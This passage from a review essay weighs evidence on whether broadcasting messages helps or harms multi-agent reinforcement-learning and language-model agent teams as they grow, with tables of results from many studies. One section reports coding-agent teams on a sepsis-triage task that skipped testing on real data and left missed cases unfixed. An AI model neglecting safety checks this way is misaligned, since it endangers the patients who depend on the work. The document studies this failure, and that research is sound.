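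The silent team's performance also varies for reasons unrelated to messages. On one benchmark in *HiComm* (2026), silent agents scored 990 under one training algorithm, and agents with the full observation scored 2,110. Two earlier communication methods, CACOM and T2MAC, scored about 1,690 and 1,550. Under another algorithm, the gap between silent and fully informed agents was less than a third as wide, so communication could improve scores much less.

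*MUTE* (2026) reports a similar problem in a StarCraft battle with ten units on each side. A team that sent only 2 per cent of the possible messages won 55 per cent of games, compared with 49 per cent for MASIA, in which every agent hears every other. The researchers point to the random starting positions and unit types, which favour methods that don't communicate. MUTE's agents first learn with messages and then learn to do without them, so the result doesn't show that a team trained in silence would have done better than MASIA.

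CommNet can also do badly in teams too small for dilution. Pina and colleagues found its results inconsistent across tasks. In a StarCraft battle of two large units against 64 small ones, the two CommNet agents spent long periods in the middle of the enemy, and one died, leaving the other to finish the game alone. Each agent received only its teammate's message, so averaging can't have diluted it.

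### A fixed team that hears more or fewer messages

One way to remove these confounds is to keep the team the same and change only how many teammates each agent hears. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast-Timescale Demand Response of Residential Loads* (2023) comes closest to doing this. Each agent switches one house's air conditioner on or off. The agents must match the houses' total power use to a target that changes every few seconds while keeping each house near its preferred temperature. An air conditioner that switches off cannot restart for 40 seconds.

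With 50 houses, the gains from hearing more neighbours levelled off at seven or eight. In a second test, the researchers trained separate agents to hear 9, 19 or 49 neighbours and ran them on 250 houses. Agents that weighted messages by attention often did best with nine. Agents that received each neighbour's message in a fixed place in their input did better with 19 than with 49. The researchers suggest that a longer input contains more information about things the agent doesn't control, which makes credit assignment harder. But an agent that hears 49 neighbours has to train among at least 50 houses, so the training team grew along with the number of messages.

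The best number of neighbours also depends on the task. When the houses differed in insulation, cooling power or restart delay, agents using attention did best if they had trained with 49 neighbours, because they needed a larger sample to judge what the group was doing.

The study also compared teams of different sizes with silent ones. The table gives the average error per house in matching the power target, in watts, where a running unit uses 6,000:

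| Houses | 10 | 50 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 434 | 215 | 132 | 107 |
| Messages weighted by attention | 247 | 158 | 115 | 101 |
| Messages in fixed places | 253 | 161 | 127 | 122 |

As the teams grew, the attention team's lead over the silent team shrank from 187 watts to 6. The attention team improved with each increase in size, but the silent team improved faster. With a thousand houses, individual errors largely cancel out, and an agent that behaves sensibly on average is good enough. Communication can therefore "barely help" in a large team even when nothing is wrong with the messages.

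With 1,000 houses, the agents with fixed-place messages did worse than agents that didn't communicate. Their error fell from 122 watts to 115 when half of the messages failed to arrive. The researchers suggest that these agents coordinated with their neighbours in ways that produced local biases, which did not cancel out over the whole group. Each agent heard at most 49 neighbours regardless of the number of houses, so the number of incoming messages can't explain why the harm appeared only in the largest group. The table reports the better of the two strongest agents from 16 training runs, which makes differences of a few watts unreliable.

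Useless messages can cause trouble even in a team of three. In Kilinc and Montana's *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Extremely Noisy Observations* (2018), three agents had to reach three landmarks. One saw the landmarks' true positions, and the other two saw false ones. In one version, each agent received all three agents' observations side by side, without averaging. These agents did reasonably well when the same agent always saw the true positions. They failed completely when that role passed to whichever agent was nearest the centre of the map, although their input contained enough information to work out whose observations were correct.

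Kilinc and Montana's method let one agent broadcast at a time. In the hardest version, it learned to choose the right speaker about 89 per cent of the time and did nearly as well as agents with a perfect, hand-coded choice. But in training it also gave agents an extra reward for moving towards whatever landmarks the broadcast showed, which the other agents didn't get, so better selection may not explain the entire gap. This evidence supports the view that irrelevant messages can prevent learning, but not that this happens only in large teams.

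*Message-Dropout* (2019) reports that agents learned faster and reached better final performance when some of their teammates' messages were randomly deleted during training. The method is meant for agents whose input grows as they exchange more information, so the result is consistent with input length being the problem. Taking a plain mean of the messages keeps that length constant.

### Three, six and nine predators

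*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) compares full communication with silence at three team sizes. Its chase task has 3, 6 or 9 predators with a limited view and one faster prey, and all the predators score when any of them touches it. The paper's own method trains agents to make use of messages that arrive intact and to disregard lost ones. The table gives average rewards over 100 test episodes:

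| Predators | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 75.9 | 138.5 | 83.4 |
| No messages | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| No messages, best result in tests with message loss | 71.2 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| The paper's own method | 134.7 | 131.8 | 78.2 |

In the first two rows, broadcasting beats silence by a wide margin at every team size. The third row casts doubt on the second. A team that uses no messages should score the same however many are lost, but with three predators the silent team's score rose from 5.2 to 71.2 as more messages were lost. It may have received messages in testing that it had never seen in training. If so, 71.2 is the fairer figure, and full communication was barely ahead with three predators. With six and nine, it was still far ahead of the silent team's best result.

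Full communication and the paper's own method both did worse with nine predators than with six, and by similar amounts; the paper's method fell from 131.8 to 78.2. The cause is probably something that affects both, such as the difficulty of coordinating nine predators or the training set-up, even though the drop in full communication resembles the failure that Jiang and Lu describe. The researchers halved the training batch size for the two larger teams because of memory limits, kept the number of training steps the same, and used a single random seed.

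Deleting messages at random during training didn't help here. With six predators, deleting a fifth of the messages lowered the score from 138.5 to 84.2.

The paper also tests three agents that must spread out to cover three landmarks. The team scored −138.7 with full communication, better than the silent team's −194.9, or −169.6 in its best test. Messages therefore don't always hurt agents that have to spread out, at least in a team of three.

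### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies team size while keeping the number of relevant senders fixed. A simple way to do so would be to run copies of a small task side by side. Suppose four blind cars share a junction and each needs to hear from the other three. Teams of 4, 12, 48 and 96 cars then have 1, 3, 12 and 24 junctions. Every car hears every other car in the team, so it always has three relevant senders, while the number of irrelevant ones rises from 0 to 8, 44 and 92. Each message includes the sender's junction number, so a receiver could in principle tell which messages matter. Road space per car, traffic, actions, the time limit and the best possible score per car stay the same at every size.

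At each size, researchers would train four kinds of team:

- cars that receive no messages
- cars that hear only the cars at their own junction
- cars that average all the messages
- cars that weight all the messages by attention

Each kind would be trained on the whole team's average reward and, separately, on individual rewards, which makes 32 combinations. CommNet's success rate in Singh and colleagues' blind-car test varied by about 14 points between runs. With that much variation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires about 32 runs per combination, or about 1,000 in all. Researchers would also need to compare teams both after equal numbers of episodes and after equal amounts of experience per network, because the larger teams gather more experience in each episode.

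The four positions predict different results as the team grows:

| Position | Averaging, shared reward | Averaging, individual rewards | Attention, shared reward | Attention, individual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant messages drown out useful ones | Falls towards silence | Falls towards silence | Falls slowly, if at all | Falls slowly, if at all |
| The training signal is at fault | Falls | Holds | Falls | Holds |
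| Large teams need sparse networks | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Broadcasting is sound | Catches up with more training | Catches up with more training | Catches up with more training | Catches up with more training |

Testing cars that hear only their own junction would best distinguish the first two positions. If irrelevant messages are the problem, these cars should do equally well at every team size under either reward. If the shared reward is the problem, they should get worse as the team grows, because crashes at other junctions would count towards their score. With 96 cars, the score would include crashes at 23 other junctions, and the added noise would mean the cars need roughly 24 times as many episodes as with four. In the dilution model, the signal-to-noise ratio for cars that average all the messages would fall from 1.06 in a team of 12 to 0.45 in a team of 48 and 0.31 in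 a team of 96.

Supporters of sparse networks would want a fifth kind of team, with an exponential graph. They could fairly object that the junctions don't suit their method, since only nearby cars matter. The experiment would therefore need a second task, in which every agent's observation is relevant to every other agent's decision. A third task, in which four agents must occupy four different landmarks, would test the bunching hypothesis. If averaging does worse than silence there with a single group of four, irrelevant messages can't be the reason.

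Existing work covers parts of this design. Vanneste and colleagues tested both averaging and attention at different team sizes, but every message in their game was relevant and every agent had its own reward. Singh and colleagues compared teams with and without messages under different types of reward, but only with averaging. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* reports that TarMAC, the strongest rival method with four agents, scored 0.02 in a navigation task with 20 agents, against 0.95 for the paper's own method. Attention alone evidently doesn't guarantee success in a larger team, but the 20-agent comparison didn't include a silent team, so we can't tell whether TarMAC's messages did any harm.

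*Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a task that nearly fixes the number of relevant agents by pairing each rover with one tower. The method's performance on this task did not deteriorate as the number of agents grew. The method uses attention in the critic, so this result concerns learning from teammates' data, not messages during play. The paper also notes that when agents share a reward, an agent's critic doesn't need to focus on particular teammates. Something similar may hold for messages, in which case attention would beat averaging by more under individual rewards than under a shared one.

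Jiang and Lu make the stronger claim that communication in a large team can impair learning, which a falling score alone would not show. For the claim to hold, the cars that average all the messages would have to do worse than silent cars with the same reward, and the gap would have to widen as the team grew from 4 cars to 96.

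## Do teams of language-model agents show the same failure?

Researchers are again raising Jiang and Lu's warning, now about teams of language-model agents. Each agent is a large language model, a network trained to continue text, that repeatedly reads, reasons, uses tools such as web search and writes to its teammates. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) lists CommNet and the attention methods that followed it as forerunners of its own rule for choosing which agents receive each agent's messages.

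The argument only partly applies to these teams. CommNet merges all messages into one vector, whereas a language model receives them separately in its context, the text it can read at once, so no information is lost when they arrive. The model also has built-in attention, which it learned to use on far more data than any team of simulated cars had. That attention still uses softmax, so its weights can become more uniform over long inputs. Most of these agents don't learn while they work together, so a noisy shared reward can't mislead them, and any harm has to arise while they read and reason.

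### The reading load

Suppose each agent writes one message of 300 tokens (words or parts of words) per round. The table compares a team in which everyone reads every message with one in which a coordinator reads all the messages and sends each teammate a 300-token reply.

| Team size | Each agent reads, broadcast | Team reads, broadcast | Team reads, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,700 | 27,000 | 5,400 |
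| 100 | 29,700 | 2,970,000 | 59,400 |

In a 100-agent discussion, agents that keep earlier rounds in their context overflow a 128,000-token window in the fifth round. Models with smaller windows overflow sooner. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026) calculate that with 200-token messages, each agent in a group of 64 would receive 12,600 tokens per round, three times the context window of the models they ran.

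Agents also use tokens on things other than broadcasting. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents, and more beyond that. But higher token use doesn't show that the agents' answers get worse.

### Sparse debate and what followed

Researchers first tried to reduce this load in debates, where agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) had six agents debate over graphs in which, for example, each agent read the answers of two neighbours instead of all five teammates. AgentPrune, also first released in 2024, removes redundant links from the graph. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) says early work found that sparse debate matched or beat full debate with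 less computation. It also reports that a simple rule assigning random, distinct peers is more cost-efficient than learned graphs. Random graphs also did surprisingly well against ExpoComm.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports that the third early system, MacNet, scaled teams past a thousand agents and that its gains levelled off along a logistic curve. The paper's own experiments suggest why the choice of graph often matters so little in debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna varied how many peers each agent read and for how many rounds, and found that agreement depended mainly on the product of the two. In a team of 30 working on hard arithmetic problems, agents reached nearly the same agreement (between 0.52 and 0.55, where 1 is full consensus) whether they read one peer for six rounds or two peers for three. A sparse graph mostly slows the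 drift towards consensus, and extra rounds make up for the delay.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, compared teams with equal budgets that searched for formulas to fit data. The teams differed in who could see whose work and when. No communication structure was best in every setting, and ranking the designs required knowing both the communication structure and the rule that picks the final answer.

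### All-to-all teams against silent ones

The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. It covers 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, with the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget throughout. One design has agents work separately, with no messages between them, and another has every agent debate with every other. Success rates for these two designs and for a single agent were:

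| Task | Single agent | Team without messages | All-to-all team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% |
| Web browsing | 32% | 21% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% |
| Fixing software issues | 52% | 44% | 49% |
| Average of six benchmarks | 47% | 37% | 48% |

Teams that used all-to-all messaging did better than silent teams in each of these rows. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of messaging, because the silent team's outputs were joined together without a vote or any cross-checking. The broadcasting team beat a single agent by only one point on average, but did much worse than the single agent on Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before and splitting up the work wastes effort.

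These teams had at most four agents. In a separate test with one to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven and then declined, while all-to-all teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. Overload could explain the decline, but so could the fixed budget, which leaves each agent less room to reason as the team grows. Kim and colleagues found that the number of reasoning turns rose as 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. That is about 24 turns for three agents and a predicted 157 for ten. In their regression, neither team size nor the number of messages per turn significantly predicted success. This is weak evidence that messages are harmless, because each design had a single message rate across all the benchmarks.

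Smaller studies from the same period disagree about the best team size. *OSC* (2025) reports win rates on an instruction-following test of 72.3 per cent with two agents, 81.4 with six and 77.5 with ten. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar rise and fall between two and eight agents, even with the context length fixed, and concluded that the fall was caused by coordination overhead rather than long inputs. In that study, accuracy on abstract algebra rose from 60.8 per cent with two agents to 72.5 with four, then fell to 64.7 with eight. Those percentages would fit a test of only 51 questions, in which case the fall is a difference of four answers.

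Other results favour larger teams. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested one, three, five and seven agents on research tasks. Larger teams generally did better, though they sometimes did worse, and they used steadily more tokens. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks in total when the team doubled from 10 to 20 agents. Efficiency dropped, from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because agents struggled to handle requests and submit finished work in time.

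### A hundred agents with separate data

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, went up to 100 agents and varied who hears whom. They split the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The agents could use one of three channels: broadcasts, messages to named recipients, or shared files. Success rates, averaged over all the team sizes, were:

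| Model | Broadcast | Named recipients | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.4% | 38.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 4.5% | 10.5% | 9.5% |

Broadcasting was slightly ahead for the strongest model and behind for the other two. The averages don't show whether it fell behind as the teams grew, as we would expect if broadcasting fails in large teams.

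With all channels combined, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 61 per cent in pairs to 18 per cent in teams of 100. Part of that fall came from the total data growing with the team, rather than from communication. A single GPT-OSS agent that held all the data also fell from 97 to 20 per cent on the simplest tasks as the data grew.

The larger teams also communicated less. DeepSeek agents sent an average of 2.8 messages per possible sender and receiver in teams of two, and 0.14 in teams of 100. In the runs whose logs the researchers examined, the most common failure was answering before hearing from enough teammates, which happened in 37 per cent of runs. One agent in a team of 100 submitted its answer after contacting 28 teammates. Teams failed to agree in 30 per cent of the runs, and in 29 per cent an agent received all the data and still calculated wrongly. Overload could explain some of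 those miscalculations, but it can't explain why agents answered too early.

### Does irrelevant text lower accuracy?

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran the cleanest placebo test. In teams of up to 30, agents answered a question alone, then revised their answer twice after reading one of three things: their teammates' answers, their own previous answer, or answers to unrelated questions cut to the same length. Team accuracy didn't depend on which they read. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy started at about 10 per cent and rose by 18 points when agents reread their own answers and by 16 when they debated. The gain came from trying the question again, and 29 off-topic messages did not reduce it.

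Debate did make the agents' answers more alike, while irrelevant messages left their variety unchanged. This can be measured by the effective team size, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between agents' answers. At a correlation of 0.5, a team of 30 is equivalent to 1.9 independent agents, and a team of any size is equivalent to at most 2. On the arithmetic problems, 30 debating agents were equivalent to about 1.8 independent agents, while 30 agents reading their own answers or the placebo were equivalent to about 6.

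Every agent in a debate already has the whole question, though, so no message is essential. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested a task in which one message was essential. One agent held a table of yes-or-no entries, another knew which entry mattered, and a final reader had to give its value. With a table of 1,024 entries, the reader answered 22 of 25 cases correctly when it received the whole table in compact form, and all 25 when the second agent first asked for the entry it needed. The reader of the full table also got all 25 when allowed eight times as much reasoning, so the 1,023 irrelevant entries caused at most three errors. These results are close to what the theorems about free evidence predict for a receiver with enough computation. Asking first helps only if the agents do ask, and a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, left out the query in 32 of 50 exchanges.

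Siboni and colleagues found much larger harm, which came from repetition. In one benchmark, HiddenBench, all agents share facts that favour a wrong answer, while the right answer depends on private facts, each held by a single agent. The researchers increased the group from 4 to 64 agents without adding private facts. This comes close to the missing experiment, because the number of relevant senders stays fixed while the number of other senders grows. Under ordinary messaging, the accuracy of groups running Olmo, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 23 per cent with 4 agents to 8 per cent with 64. Each agent heard from six random teammates per round, so agents in larger groups were also less likely to hear from those with private facts. However, letting agents hear from everyone did not raise accuracy.

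The researchers then put a router between the agents. It checks which original facts each message restates and forwards each fact once, only to agents that lack it. It leaves out the sender's reasoning and answer. With the router, groups of Qwen3-8B stayed between 80 and 86 per cent correct at every size. In a group of 64, each shared fact arrived about 41 times per agent before the router removed the copies. When the researchers let the copies through, accuracy in groups of 16 and 32 fell to between 42 and 53 per cent. Repeating each shared fact eight times to a single model, with no team, also lowered its accuracy.

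The dilution argument is about irrelevant text, which isn't quite the same as repeated text, and the repeated facts in this benchmark were designed to mislead. Teammates' opinions did about as much harm as the repeated facts. Adding the senders' reasoning and answers back to the routed facts reduced accuracy in groups of 16 from 88 to 44 per cent for Qwen and from 88 to 54 per cent for Olmo.

Mistaken answers also spread in other experiments. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) compared agents that received no message, a teammate's message, or a message with the opposite conclusion. A wrong message changed a correct answer in up to 32 per cent of cases, and in 94 per cent of the harmful cases the researchers audited, the receiver copied the sender's specific mistake. But messages often helped agents that would otherwise have been wrong. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026)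 measured both effects on medical questions, where full-text messages scored 80 per cent for correcting wrong answers but only 42 per cent for preserving right ones.

### Group chats and diffused responsibility

Some teams do badly even when their agents have few messages to read. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a tool that let agents message any teammate did not improve results. Teams of the weakest model, Luna, lost 4.4 to 7.1 points when they had the tool. With minimal guidance, a Luna team wrote about 4,000 characters per task, or roughly a thousand tokens, far too little to overload an agent. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that received each worker's results anyway.

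Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested a group chat directly. A manager and eight coders had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task set two goals that could not both be met: catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. In the basic team, the manager handed out the work and the coders couldn't message each other. The researchers then gave all nine agents a shared chat, or instead had the manager make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system. The table shows the change in the safety score, in percentage points, compared with the basic team:

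| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with a safety lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | +60 | +54 | +79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | −1 |

The chat closed most of the gap between the team and a single agent for one model, less than half for another, and none for Opus 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the chat raised the team's score by about 4 points on average, a third of the single agent's lead.

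Overload is a poor explanation for these results. The gap was widest when the coders had no messages from each other to read, and opening a channel to everyone never lowered the sepsis score by more than 3 points. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in the basic team were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice missed cases, and to try to fix the ones they noticed. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's lead and 74 per cent of the chat's gain. Naming one responsible coder helped even though nobody had less to read, but telling every coder they were personally responsible did not reliably help.

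The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the percentages don't establish cause. On the recommender, the behaviours explained only 13 per cent of the chat's gain, a share that was not statistically significant. All the teams had nine agents, so a chat could still overload a team of a hundred.

### Which position fits these teams

The credit explanation applies mainly to agents that train together, as some language-model agents now do. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes Agent Q-Mix, which uses a QMIX-style team value to learn who should write to whom in each round. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards a model for sharing information, for asking for it and for the answer it gives privately. It samples and scores several possible messages from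 the same point in a conversation, and it credits statements and questions within a message separately. This addresses the same problem as SCoUT's counterfactual critic, but neither method has yet shown whether better credit would make a large broadcasting team succeed.

Agents in sparse networks read far less, and in debates they seem to lose little accuracy. Sparse networks are riskier when one agent holds a fact that everyone needs. In a group of 64, an agent that hears from six random teammates has about a 10 per cent chance per round of hearing from the one that holds a particular fact. Siboni and colleagues' groups fell further behind full access as they grew, even with the router removing copies. Supporters of sparse networks could fairly object to this test, because the router forwarded only facts that a sender had held from the start, so information could not travel from agent to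 agent as it does in ExpoComm. Writing to chosen recipients can also go wrong. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), two honest agents exchanged over a hundred messages about one meeting because they kept acknowledging each other after booking it.

The evidence best fits the fourth position, that giving every agent access to all the information is sound and the failures come from how agents write, merge and act on messages. Supporters of selection are right that filtering messages helps the receiver, but the filter has to remove copies and teammates' conclusions more than irrelevant facts. This conclusion is best supported for teams of up to about ten agents. Siboni and colleagues' router stayed accurate with up to 64 agents only when the amount of evidence needed stayed the same. When that amount grew with the team, accuracy fell because the router delivered less of the evidence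 and the agents had trouble combining what they received.
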